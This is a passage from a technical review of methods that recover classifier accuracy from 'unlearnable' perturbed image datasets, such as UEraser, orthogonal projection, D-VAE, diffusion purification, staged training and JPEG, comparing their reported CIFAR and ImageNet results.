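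OPS is different because the shortcut is a single pixel. Cutout erases it from some of the images, so the network has to use the rest of the image. In CutMix, the pixel is either present or gone, so the network cannot infer from it what fraction of the label belongs to each class. Mixup only weakens the pixel in proportion to λ, which is probably why it helps least on OPS.

Results for Mixup vary between studies. *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports 58.51% accuracy on EM, still far below clean training. Other remedies for overfitting also fail. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports clean accuracy below 29% with dropout, weight decay and two automatic augmentation schemes. These techniques discourage a network from memorising individual images, but the perturbation follows a general rule that holds across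 the whole training set.

### UEraser: training on the highest-loss augmentation

Qin and colleagues combine much stronger augmentation with the idea behind adversarial training. Their method, UEraser, draws K random transformations T for each perturbed image x̂, computes the network's loss on every result, and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \mathcal{L}(F(T_{ik}(\hat{x}_i);\theta),y_i).$$

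On CIFAR-10, K is 5 for the first 50 epochs and 1 afterwards. Each transformation can apply a fractal pattern of brightness and contrast changes, an operation from a standard collection called TrivialAugment, and a random shuffle of the colour channels. These operations can change a pixel by far more than 8/255, so the result often lies well outside the region that adversarial training searches. The method assumes that these changes stop the perturbation from predicting the label but leave the object recognisable. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee here, because the clean image is generally not among the transformed versions.

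UEraser raised accuracy from 21.24% to 93.38% on EM data and from 12.04% to 93.16% on AR data, while lowering accuracy on clean data by about one point. Most of the recovery comes from the augmentations. On EM, TrivialAugment alone gave 48.81%, adding the channel shuffle gave 69.24%, and all three operations gave 90.78%. The large effect of shuffling is consistent with the strong colour differences in EM perturbations. Choosing the highest-loss version added another 2.6 points on EM, 5.5 on REM and 0.15 on LSP.

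Keeping K at 5 for 300 epochs gave 95.24% accuracy on EM, slightly above the 94.78% from ordinary training on clean data. The clean-data training did not use the same augmentations, so this comparison does not show that the perturbed data is as good as clean data.

Other groups measured lower accuracy with UEraser on EM. Zhu, Yu and Gao got 86.37%, Dang and colleagues got 86.11%, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, got only 67.11%. Short training may explain part of the gap, since the last group's standard schedule was 60 epochs and Qin and colleagues say that even UEraser's faster variant needs more than 150 to converge.

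The original experiments also left out TAP. The same three groups recovered only 47% to 56% accuracy on TAP or similar error-maximising perturbations. The channel shuffle does little against TAP because its fine patterns hardly depend on colour. Shuffling does not disrupt AR's fine patterns either, so UEraser's success on AR must come from its other operations. Repeat measurements on AR range from 49.14% to 87.21%.

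Recovery also depends on image size. Qin and colleagues shrank a 100-class subset of ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels and recovered 71.47% accuracy on EM. At 224 by 224 pixels, Yu, Wang and colleagues recovered only 3.82% on EM but 71.38% on TAP, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern.

A protector who knows about UEraser can optimise EM perturbations through the same augmentations. When Qin and colleagues tried this, UEraser still recovered accuracy to between 89.07% and 92.55%. Tripling the EM budget to 24/255 lowered UEraser's accuracy to 84.59%. Their comparison with grayscale is less reliable, since they report 78.05% for grayscale on EM, well below the 89% to 93% that other groups got.

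Zhu, Yu and Gao developed a combination of augmentation and adversarial noise that needs less computation. They assume that a very small network can fit the perturbation. They adversarially train a two-layer network on the perturbed data, compute noise that raises its loss, and add that noise to the images once. They then train the large network with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional grayscale conversion. On EM data, accuracy was 10.72% with the noise alone, 75.62% with the augmentations alone, and 88.01% with both. Accuracy was again lowest on error-maximising perturbations, at 61.19%.

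### Orthogonal projection

A linear classifier can often find the perturbation, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use one to remove it:

1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and one column for each of the ten classes.
2. Factor W into QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions as the columns of W.
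3. Replace each image x̂ with (I − QQᵀ)x̂, which removes everything in the image that lies along those directions.
4. Train the network on the resulting images.

The method works best when all images of class c share one perturbation v_c. Ten such perturbations span at most ten dimensions, so ten weight vectors can cover them. If they do, then

$$(I-QQ^\top)(x+v_c)=(I-QQ^\top)x,$$

and the perturbation disappears completely, while 3,062 of the image's 3,072 dimensions remain.

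Projection lowered accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 90.16%. After projection, accuracy was 90.37% for random noise shared within each class, 89.98% for class-wise EM, 87.99% for LSP and 87.94% for OPS. Projection therefore removes nearly all the damage from these four, including OPS, on which adversarial training reached only 11.77%. The altered pixels can be identified almost exactly from the classifier's weights.

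Projection failed on AR, where accuracy was 13.03% with it and 13.77% without it. The AR patterns are not linearly separable, and a simple example shows how a convolutional network can detect a pattern that a linear classifier cannot. Suppose the perturbations in one class alternate between + and − from pixel to pixel, while those in another have the same sign everywhere. In both classes, half the images have all the signs reversed. Every pixel then has an average perturbation of zero in both classes, and no linear rule can separate two classes with the same average. A convolutional filter that adds neighbouring pixels can separate them, because it gives zero everywhere for the alternating pattern and a large positive or negative value for the constant one.

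Autoregressive (AR) textures are defined by relations between neighbouring pixels. A linear classifier assigns a fixed weight to each pixel position, so it mostly fails to capture these relations. Its weights after training on AR images will mainly reflect the photographs, so projection removes useful picture content and leaves the texture in place.

Linear separability does not guarantee that projection will work either. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a linear classifier could fit 99.99% of EM images when each image had its own perturbation, but projection recovered only 65.17% accuracy on such data. A single linear rule can classify the images, but removing it can leave other patterns that also predict the label. Perturbations that differ between images can occupy many more than ten directions.

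Projection reached only 14.74% accuracy on TAP and 25.83% on REM. Their perturbations are separable on their own but hard to find once added to the photographs. Projection works only when the perturbation occupies few directions and stands out from the images.

The number of removed directions also grows with the number of classes. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested a version that adds strong augmentation after projection. This version lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 77.61% to 33.12%, though the augmentation may have caused some of that loss.

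### D-VAE: separating the perturbation with a limited autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of that distribution. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and a standard normal distribution limits how much information about the image the code can carry.

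Yu, Wang and colleagues trained such a model directly on perturbed images and found that it removed more of the perturbation than JPEG did at the same image quality. They explain this with a single feature that has means of +δ and −δ in two classes and a standard deviation of σ within each class. With r = δ/σ, and after the feature is rescaled to unit variance, its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution satisfies

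$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

For a weakly predictive feature with r = 0.5, the divergence is at most 0.11. For a strong shortcut with r = 10, it is between 1.61 and 2.31. A tight limit should therefore distort the shortcut most. This result applies only informally to a trained autoencoder, and a simpler mechanism probably contributes. The autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, and a change of 8/255 adds very little to that error, so training only weakly favours using the limited code to preserve the perturbation.

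A tight limit also blurs the photograph. Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore add a second decoder that predicts the perturbation p̂ from the code and a trainable vector for the image's class. This model, D-VAE, minimises

$$\|\hat{x}-\tilde{x}\|_2^2+\|(\hat{x}-\tilde{x})-\hat{p}\|_2^2+\gamma\,\max(\mathrm{KL},\kappa),$$

where x̃ is the rebuilt image, κ is the target for the KL divergence and γ is a weight. The second term trains p̂ to match what the first decoder failed to rebuild. The procedure has two stages:

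1. Train with a low κ, so that most of the perturbation ends up in the part the first decoder fails to rebuild. Subtract p̂ from every image.
2. Train a new D-VAE on the result with a higher κ. Subtract its p̂, pass the images through the model once more, and keep the rebuilt versions.

D-VAE needs labels but no clean images. It assumes that perturbations within a class are either similar enough for the second decoder to predict or faint enough for the first decoder to leave out. To test whether the second decoder can predict them, Yu, Wang and colleagues trained D-VAE on a perturbed 1% of CIFAR-10 and used it to perturb the rest. Networks trained on the combined set reached only 10.09% accuracy for EM and 15.58% for LSP, so D-VAE had learned perturbations that worked on new images.

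Clean accuracy after purification was 91.42% on EM, 91.20% on LSP and 91.77% on AR, compared with 93.29% on clean data purified the same way. Subtraction removes patterns shared within a class and rebuilding removes fine texture, so they work on different perturbations. With only the first subtraction, accuracy was 93.47% on LSP but 11.49% on AR and 21.12% on TAP. Without it, accuracy recovered to about 91% on AR and TAP but fell to 66.76% on LSP and 51.71% on OPS.

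This is surprising for AR, because adding D-VAE's predicted perturbations to clean CIFAR-10 made it unlearnable. The predictions were somewhat weaker than the original perturbations, so subtracting them probably left a fainter pattern that still predicted the label.

REM was the hardest perturbation for D-VAE, which reached 86.38% accuracy at the usual budget and 79.18% at 16/255. The method worked well on full-size ImageNet photographs, with accuracies of 72.56% to 76.56% on four perturbations, compared with 76.78% on purified clean data.

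### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. In *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie use one to purify perturbed data, with a method called AVATAR. Diffusion purification starts by adding random noise to the perturbed image,

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,\hat{x}+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

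where a smaller a_t means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Adding noise alone does not help much, since a network can still find the average pattern. The second step matters more, because a model trained on clean images tends to fill in detail typical of clean images.

AVATAR assumes that the noise it adds hides the perturbation but not the object. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested it with a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the purified data reached 89.54% accuracy on EM, 89.13% on TAP and 89.64% on AR, almost the same as the 89.61% on purified clean data. Accuracy was lower on LSP (81.15%) and OPS (71.62%). With larger perturbation budgets, it fell to 41.70% on LSP and 52.26% on REM.

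Diffusion purification is probably less effective at removing smooth patches because the noise it adds is independent at each pixel. Averaging over an 8-by-8 patch reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of eight and leaves the patch's brightness unchanged. The diffusion model may therefore preserve an LSP patch as part of the photograph.

The need for clean data limits the practical value of these figures. Someone who has all of clean CIFAR-10 can train a classifier on it directly and get about 94.6% accuracy. A diffusion model trained on other, similar images would be more useful, but the AVATAR results on CIFAR-10 do not measure how well that works.

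### Staged training

Unlike the methods so far, which change the images, Dang and colleagues' method changes how fast each layer learns. They noticed that when ResNet-18 trains on perturbed CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy both rise for about three epochs before test accuracy collapses. This happens because the network briefly learns from the photographs before it switches to learning from the perturbation.

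To find out which layers matter most, one study copied either the early or the late layers from a network trained on clean data, froze them, and trained the rest on perturbed data. Accuracy on clean data was higher when the early layers were the copied ones. The study concluded that early layers pick up the perturbation first and pass it on to the later ones.

Their method, progressive staged training, tries to stop this switch. After every epoch, the trainer measures how tightly the network's features cluster by class on a small sample of the perturbed training images. Shortcuts produce unusually tight, well-separated clusters. If the measure exceeds a threshold, the trainer restores the previous epoch's weights, raises a counter τ by one and multiplies the learning rate of layer i by

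$$\alpha_i=1-\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(i/(\beta\tau)-l\big)},$$

where l is the number of layers and β sets how many layers each adjustment affects. With l = 20 and β = 1/5, the first adjustment nearly stops learning in about the first four layers, and each later one adds about four more. For CIFAR-10 they set β to 1/2, at which their rule allows only one adjustment, covering about half the network.

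The method assumes that the network learns useful features before the shortcut takes over and that tight clusters reveal when this happens. On ResNet-18, it reached 82.48% accuracy on TAP and 82.11% on AR, but only 58.63% on EM and 42.73% on LSP. Adding random colour changes and then fine-tuning the whole network raised EM to 87.05% and LSP to 79.69%. Slowing the early layers seems to work best on fine patterns, while smooth patterns also need the colour changes. The full method does less well on some other architectures. On TAP, it reached only 51.38% with VGG-16 and 46.63% with DenseNet-121.

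Dang and colleagues report large gains for staged training over adversarial training, but their adversarial training baseline used a radius of 4/255 and reached only 22.21% accuracy on LSP, compared with 84.59% in Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests. The gains therefore do not show that staged training beats well-tuned adversarial training.

### Comparing results and requirements

Cai and colleagues compare D-VAE, orthogonal projection, and Zhu, Yu and Gao's combination of noise and augmentation. Their figures for D-VAE and projection match the original papers to the second decimal place, so Cai and colleagues probably copied those figures instead of repeating the experiments. The next table combines their comparison with results from the papers above, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the range from other groups' tests of UEraser.

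| Training data | UEraser, original | UEraser, other groups | Noise and augmentation | Projection | AVATAR | D-VAE | Staged training, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.66 | 92.27 | 92.76 | 90.16 | 89.61 | 93.29 | 93.79 |
| EM | 93.38 | 67.11–86.37 | 88.01 | 65.17 | 89.54 | 91.42 | 87.05 |
| REM | 91.02 | 64.99–78.39 | 79.28 | 25.83 | 86.06 | 86.38 | 78.86 |
| TAP | – | 47.46–55.84 | 61.19 | 14.74 | 89.13 | 90.48 | 85.08 |
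| LSP | 85.07 | 80.39–80.58 | 64.34 | 87.99 | 81.15 | 91.20 | 79.69 |
| AR | 93.16 | 49.14–87.21 | 80.20 | 13.03 | 89.64 | 91.77 | 87.51 |
| OPS | – | 64.02–69.75 | 78.83 | 87.94 | 71.62 | 88.95 | 76.19 |

D-VAE has the most consistent results, with accuracy of at least 86% on every perturbation. However, these figures come from the group that developed it, and such figures can fall sharply when others repeat the tests, as UEraser's did. Cai and colleagues' own perturbation, FUSE, keeps accuracy between 10% and 25% under the three methods they compare.

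The methods differ in what the trainer needs. The running times below come from Dang and colleagues, who used eight A100 GPUs and averaged over six architectures. LE, by Jiang and colleagues, is another diffusion method.

| Countermeasure | Extra clean images | Extra model | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 0.7–0.8 |
| UEraser | None | None | 1.5–1.7 |
| LE | Many, to train the diffusion model | Diffusion model | 2.2–2.7 |
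| Staged training, full | None | None | 3.0–3.6 |
| Adversarial training | None | None | 5.1–5.3 |
| Orthogonal projection | None | Linear classifier | – |
| D-VAE | None | Two autoencoders, trained in turn | – |

Projection needs the least computation of the special methods, since it adds only 20 epochs of training for a linear classifier and one pass over the images. D-VAE needs more computation before training, but the trainer can then use the purified images for any number of networks. UEraser, staged training and adversarial training repeat their extra computation for every new network. Qin and colleagues note that UEraser can process its five versions of an image in parallel, while the steps of an adversarial attack must run one after another.

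### Adding clean data

The trainer may not need any of these methods if some of the data is clean. Dang and colleagues varied the share of perturbed images in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 as usual, with these clean accuracies in percent:

| Share perturbed | EM | REM | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.41 | 92.41 | 92.41 |
| 20% | 93.12 | 92.15 | 93.09 |
| 40% | 92.04 | 91.75 | 91.50 |
| 60% | 90.72 | 89.29 | 90.11 |
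| 80% | 83.90 | 84.65 | 85.19 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 21.86 | 13.67 |

Accuracy stays near 84% or 85% when four-fifths of the images are perturbed, and collapses only when no clean images are left. Liu, Zhao and Larson report a similar 86.63% at the same share. A network can fit the perturbed images through the shortcut, but this does not lower its loss on the clean ones. It has to learn features of the photographs themselves to classify the clean images, and it uses the same features on clean test images.

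High accuracy on a mixed dataset can come almost entirely from the clean images. When 80% of the images are perturbed, the trainer still has 10,000 clean ones, and Yu and colleagues' earlier test reached 82.6% accuracy with only 5,000. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's 2026 test, which perturbed half of CIFAR-10 with their linear-surrogate method, adding the perturbed half to the clean half barely raised accuracy and did not lower it. Perturbations can therefore keep protected images from improving the trainer's model even when they don't ruin it.

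When only part of a dataset is perturbed, a countermeasure can make that part useful again. With 80% of the images perturbed, Yu, Wang and colleagues reached accuracies between 90.86% and 92.26% on seven perturbations by detecting the perturbed images and purifying them with D-VAE. JPEG gave only 83.01% to 85.34%, about the same as ordinary training on EM, REM and LSP in Dang and colleagues' tests. With 20% perturbed, JPEG gave about 85%, below the 92% or more that ordinary training reached on those three. On OPS, however, ordinary training reached only 82.45%, slightly below JPEG's 85.12%. Full staged training also lowered accuracy on REM, from 92.15% to 81.04%, with 20% perturbed.

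Detection lets the trainer avoid processing most of the clean images. Yu, Wang and colleagues' detector found essentially all the perturbed images at every proportion of perturbed data they tested, but it also flagged clean ones. When 20% of the data was perturbed, clean images made up 29% of those flagged for EM and 53% for LSP. Flagging clean images does limited damage, since D-VAE lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by only about 1.3 points.

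Clean data helps less when each class has few images. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, perturbing 80% of the training set with EM lowered accuracy from 70.77% to 56.38%. The clean data also has to include images from the affected class. Qin and colleagues perturbed every truck in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the other nine classes clean. A network trained on this data correctly classified only 40 of 1,000 clean test trucks and labelled 674 as cars. Training with UEraser raised the number correctly classified to 898.

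## Why recovered accuracy stays below clean accuracy

Most countermeasures leave accuracy below the level that ordinary training reaches on clean data. Part of this gap has nothing to do with the perturbation, because the countermeasure would lower accuracy on clean data too. Let A₀ be the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data. For a given countermeasure, let A_clean be its accuracy on clean training data and A_pert its accuracy on perturbed training data. Then

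$$A_0-A_{\text{pert}}=\underbrace{(A_0-A_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{countermeasure cost}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{pert}})}_{\text{residual poisoning}}.$$

In Liu, Zhao and Larson's CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean accuracy A₀ is 94.68%. JPEG at quality 10 gives 85.38% on clean data and 81.50% on EM data. The EM result is 13.18 percentage points below A₀, of which 9.30 are also lost on clean data and 3.88 are residual poisoning. Adversarial training leaves a gap of 9.88 points on EM, of which 9.69 are also lost on clean data. Someone training on EM data would therefore gain more from a countermeasure that lowers clean accuracy less than from one that removes more of the poisoning. On NTGA, JPEG leaves a gap of 25.19 points, of which 15.89 are residual poisoning. NTGA is the only one of the twelve perturbations for which the residual poisoning with JPEG exceeds the loss on clean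 data.

Liu, Chen and Zhang ran similar tests in 2026, with an A₀ of 91.45%. The table splits both groups' results, in percentage points. It lists two values for LSP where the 2023 paper gives two accuracies.

| | JPEG at quality 10, 2023 | JPEG at quality 10, 2026 | Adversarial training, 2023 | Adversarial training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure cost | 9.30 | 7.55 | 9.69 | 10.86 |
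| Residual: EM | 3.88 | 2.96 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Residual: REM | 3.10 | 1.11 | 2.00 | −2.08 |
| Residual: TAP | 1.51 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 2.82 |
| Residual: SEP | 1.01 | 1.47 | 0.87 | 8.42 |
| Residual: LSP | 2.37 or 6.69 | 4.56 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Residual: AR | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 8.87 |
| Residual: NTGA | 15.89 | 9.26 | 14.94 | 3.06 |
| Residual: PIL | – | 7.19 | – | 1.34 |

The defenses lower clean accuracy by similar amounts in both years, and most of the JPEG residuals are also similar. The adversarial training residuals for SEP, AR and NTGA differ by 7 to 12 points between the two years. The 2023 attack used ten steps and the 2026 attack used seven of the same size, which seems too small a difference to explain this. Cai and colleagues also list adversarial training results for clean data, EM, LSP and AR, but these match the 2023 figures to the second decimal place and are probably copied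 from them.

A negative residual means the network did better on perturbed data than on clean data under the same countermeasure. For REM the difference is about two points, so residuals of that size may be due to chance. The split also assumes that a countermeasure lowers accuracy as much on perturbed data as on clean data, which need not be true.

### Why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data

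The usual explanation is that adversarial training discards predictive features that a change within the training radius can reverse. In the Gaussian example, zeroing thousands of such features lowered accuracy on clean data from 98.7% to 84.1%.

In Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment, networks learned to classify clean images from TAP perturbations rather than from the objects pictured. This is evidence that photographs contain fragile features too. A change of at most 8/255 can therefore carry much of the information needed to classify photographs, and a network that must withstand every change of that size cannot rely on this information.

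A larger radius makes more features fragile, so the cost should grow with the radius. Liu, Chen and Zhang trained at four radii against perturbations with their standard budgets, and their accuracies give the following split in percentage points:

| | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure cost | 3.14 | 5.04 | 10.86 | 31.30 |
| Residual: EM | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −2.38 |
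| Residual: LSP | 18.66 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Residual: TAP | 7.75 | 2.48 | 2.82 | 0.14 |
| Residual: AR | 17.24 | 13.30 | 8.87 | −4.14 |
| Residual: REM | 59.30 | 43.57 | −2.08 | −2.73 |

The best radius minimizes the total accuracy lost to adversarial training itself and to the remaining poisoning. For LSP, TAP and AR, this radius is 4/255, half of the usual ℓ∞ budget. REM needs 8/255 because its protector designed it to withstand adversarial training at smaller radii. At 16/255, little or no poisoning remains, but adversarial training itself lowers accuracy by 31 points.

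For EM the best radius is only 2/255, where the total gap is 4.41 points. In the sweep by Zhu, Yu and Gao, however, accuracy on EM stayed near chance at that radius. The results may differ because Zhu, Yu and Gao trained without random crops and flips, or because the two groups used different versions of EM. A trainer therefore cannot rely on such a small radius.

### Why compression lowers accuracy on clean data

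JPEG lowers accuracy because it removes image detail that helps a network recognise objects. The size of the loss depends on the task. The low-pass filter that Cai and colleagues used lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data by 0.12 points on SVHN, 4.25 on CIFAR-10 and 13.07 on CIFAR-100. Telling a hundred kinds of object apart takes finer detail than reading a house number, for which the coarse shape is enough.

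Another possible cause is that the trainer compresses only the training images, so the network is tested on sharper images than it was trained on. If this mismatch were the main problem, compressing the test images too should raise accuracy. But when Liu, Zhao and Larson tried this, accuracy for the network trained on clean data fell from 85.38% to 79.56%.

The extra detail in sharp test images therefore helps the network more than the mismatch hurts it. The mismatch may still do some harm, because the 5.82-point drop from compressing the test images is the net effect of removing both the mismatch and useful detail. Grayscale isolates the mismatch better, since colour matters less for recognising these objects. For clean training data, converting the test images to grayscale as well barely changed the result, so the mismatch seems to matter little there.

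The same experiment also changes the estimate of residual poisoning:

| Training data, JPEG at quality 10 | Accuracy on original test images (%) | Accuracy on compressed test images (%) | Residual, original (points) | Residual, compressed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.38 | 79.56 | – | – |
| EM | 81.50 | 78.96 | 3.88 | 0.60 |
| REM | 82.28 | 79.39 | 3.10 | 0.17 |
| Deep Confuse | 81.84 | 79.41 | 3.54 | 0.15 |
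| LSP | 78.69 | 68.73 | 6.69 | 10.83 |
| NTGA | 69.49 | 62.84 | 15.89 | 16.72 |

On compressed test images, networks trained on EM, REM and Deep Confuse do almost as well as the one trained on clean data. They fall behind on uncompressed images because they benefit less from the added detail. Faint traces of the perturbation may have caused them to misinterpret fine detail, which compressing the test images removes, but nobody has tested this. With LSP and NTGA, accuracy stays well below clean accuracy on both kinds of test image, so their perturbations must still interfere with learning after compression.

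### Larger budgets

A larger perturbation budget can greatly increase residual poisoning, but it does not change how much accuracy the countermeasure loses on clean data. When Liu, Zhao and Larson doubled the EM budget to 16/255, the residual rose from 3.88 to 21.94 points with JPEG and from 0.19 to 23.41 with adversarial training. The JPEG figure is uncertain because the paper's appendix reports a higher accuracy, which would put the residual at only 1.06 points.

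The effect on other perturbations was smaller. REM's residual rose to 8.79 points with JPEG and 4.85 with adversarial training, while those of TAP and SEP stayed below two points with both countermeasures. Grayscale did worse on REM, with 42.85% accuracy at the doubled budget and a residual of almost 50 points, even though grayscale by itself lowers accuracy by only 2.27 points.

The trainer can respond to a larger budget by training with a larger radius, which reduces residual poisoning but also lowers accuracy. In the 2026 tests, adversarial training at 16/255 reached only 60.15% on clean data, so matching the protector's doubled budget would lose about as much accuracy as it recovered on EM. An intermediate radius might do better, as it does at the standard budget.

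The protector cannot keep raising the budget, because the perturbations become visible. A larger budget also does not always lower accuracy much. When Cai and colleagues trained on low-pass filtered images with their FUSE perturbation, accuracy was already 15.53% at a budget of 2/255 and fell only to 9.12% at 32/255, compared with 90.41% for filtered clean data.

### Lost information or a remaining shortcut

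Residual poisoning could also occur because the perturbation has destroyed information that no countermeasure could restore. Zhang and colleagues try to destroy information by making images of different classes more alike. They estimate that this raises the lowest error any classifier could reach on the CIFAR-10 training set from 5.65% to 24.53%. If that were the true limit, at least about a quarter of the perturbed images would have ambiguous content.

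However, the estimate depends on how similar two images are in the features of a ResNet-18. Another network, or the same one after adversarial training, may separate images that the original network represents similarly. People can still recognise the objects after a change of 8/255, so the unavoidable error is probably much lower than estimated. The estimate also applies to classifying perturbed images, while clean accuracy is measured on unperturbed ones. The adversarially trained network reached 74.5%, close to the 75.5% that the estimate would allow, but this is weak evidence that lost information caused the gap from clean accuracy, since adversarial training alone usually lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

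### More classes and larger images

CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset both have 100 classes, but only the ImageNet images are larger than those in CIFAR-10. Comparing the three datasets gives some idea of how class count and image size affect each part of the gap. The next table splits Liu, Zhao and Larson's results for JPEG at quality 10. All rows except the first are in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
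|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clean data (%) | 94.68 | 77.44 | 62.04 |
| Countermeasure cost | 9.30 | 19.65 | 3.84 |
| Residual: EM | 3.88 | 1.78 | 8.32 |
| Residual: LSP | 2.37 or 6.69 | 4.30 | 27.42 |
| Residual: REM | 3.10 | 2.02 | 40.04 |

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy lost to JPEG itself doubles, but the residuals stay small. More classes therefore increase the accuracy lost to JPEG without making these perturbations harder to remove. Cai and colleagues' filtering results show a similar pattern. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the accuracy lost to the filter itself rose by almost 9 points, while the residuals of all five earlier perturbations fell. EM's residual, for example, fell from 66.85 to 34.56 points. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since clean accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 and the perturbations have less accuracy to remove.

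Grayscale is an exception. Its residual on LSP is 27.17 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.94 or 16.64 on CIFAR-10. A harder task can thus increase residual poisoning when the countermeasure leaves much of the perturbation in place.

On the ImageNet subset, JPEG compression itself lowers accuracy only slightly, but the accuracy gap left by the perturbation is large. Image size probably explains both, because coarse rounding within JPEG's small blocks leaves the object's shape and a slowly varying perturbation largely intact. The experiment also used only a fifth of the training images available for the subset's 100 classes, which may make the network more likely to rely on any remaining shortcut.

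The best countermeasure can change with the dataset. Grayscale lowers clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset by almost the same amount as JPEG (3.80 points). Its residual is only 13.54 points on REM but 33.94 points on TAP, where JPEG's is 13.46.

### Choosing the quality factor

Lowering the JPEG quality factor increases the accuracy lost to compression but usually reduces the loss from residual poisoning. It improves recovered accuracy only when the residual loss falls by more than the compression loss rises. In the quality sweep by Liu, Chen and Zhang, going from quality 20 to quality 10 raises the compression loss by 3.16 points. The residual loss falls by 28.46 points on LSP and 11.60 on EM, so quality 10 works better for both. On TAP and REM it falls by only 2.18 and 1.37 points, so quality 20 works better. SEP and AR do best at quality 30.

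On CIFAR-10, JPEG quality 10 is a safer choice than quality 30 for a trainer who does not know which perturbation the data contains. Quality 30 is enough for SEP and AR, and using quality 10 instead lowers accuracy by 4.65 points on SEP and 4.29 on AR. On LSP, however, quality 30 gives accuracy 39 points lower than quality 10. If the data is unperturbed, quality 10 lowers accuracy by 7.55 points with no benefit.

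Milder compression can leave some of the poisoning in place. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), JPEG at quality 75 left accuracy on clean data stable and raised accuracy on four kinds of unlearnable data by an average of 38%. But the paper's own perturbation still held accuracy to 63% after this compression, even when the protector had not prepared for JPEG. Because this setting barely affects clean accuracy, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from residual poisoning.

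*DiffUE* (2026) reports that JPEG raises accuracy on EM to only 45.22% on CIFAR-10, far below the roughly 81% that both other groups reached at quality 10. Those groups got between 42% and 52% at qualities 60 and 70, so the compression in *DiffUE* was probably milder than quality 10. WebP and HEIC, two newer image formats, also recovered only part of the accuracy. On REM, WebP gave 41.78% and HEIC 34.95%, compared with 38.12% for JPEG. The ordinary compression applied to images shared online may therefore weaken a perturbation but leave most of the accuracy gap.

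## How recovery depends on the architecture and on pretraining

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-18 networks that started with random weights. Another architecture, or a network pretrained on other images, can recover much more or much less accuracy from the same data. When accuracy stays low after a countermeasure, the perturbation may have survived it, or the network may do poorly even on the clean dataset. Distinguishing these explanations requires training each architecture on both clean and perturbed data, with and without the countermeasure.

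### A vision transformer with JPEG

Liu, Zhao and Larson trained five other networks on their twelve perturbations. Four were convolutional (ResNet-34, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2). The fifth was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. Convolutional networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, so they have a built-in assumption, called an inductive bias, that nearby pixels belong together.

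The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, and "Conv." marks the range over the four convolutional networks. The budget for TensorClog was 26/255 in this test.

| Training data | No countermeasure, Conv. | No countermeasure, ViT | Grayscale, Conv. | Grayscale, ViT | JPEG, Conv. | JPEG, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 30–35 | 18.84 | 83–87 | 63.28 | 82–85 | 56.33 |
| REM | 24–29 | 32.22 | 66–78 | 63.00 | 80–82 | 56.13 |
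| Deep Confuse | 16–18 | 24.09 | 79–84 | 44.83 | 80–83 | 53.35 |
| ShortcutGen | 29–49 | 18.11 | 81–87 | 42.22 | 76–80 | 56.27 |
| NTGA | 17–47 | 31.82 | 62–77 | 58.25 | 67–74 | 53.00 |
| TAP | 8–10 | 41.32 | 8–12 | 42.49 | 82–84 | 57.35 |
| SEP | 3–7 | 25.56 | 4–5 | 22.23 | 83–85 | 56.94 |
| Hypocritical | 78–82 | 67.49 | 70–77 | 53.02 | 83–86 | 55.17 |
| TensorClog | 78–88 | 69.86 | 62–78 | 61.86 | 83–85 | 55.51 |
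| LSP | 16–20 | 26.65 | 71–82 | 53.36 | 77–80 | 60.41 |
| AR | 14–21 | 22.91 | 62–77 | 53.22 | 84–86 | 54.88 |
| OPS | 27–40 | 30.25 | 38–44 | 21.77 | 80–83 | 62.93 |

With JPEG, the transformer reached only 56.33% on EM data, about 28 points below ResNet-34. The comparison has no result for the transformer on clean data, so the gap may not mean that JPEG failed to remove the perturbation. Small transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 are weak even without the perturbation. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a ViT reached 72.34% on clean data, compared with 94.66% for ResNet-18.

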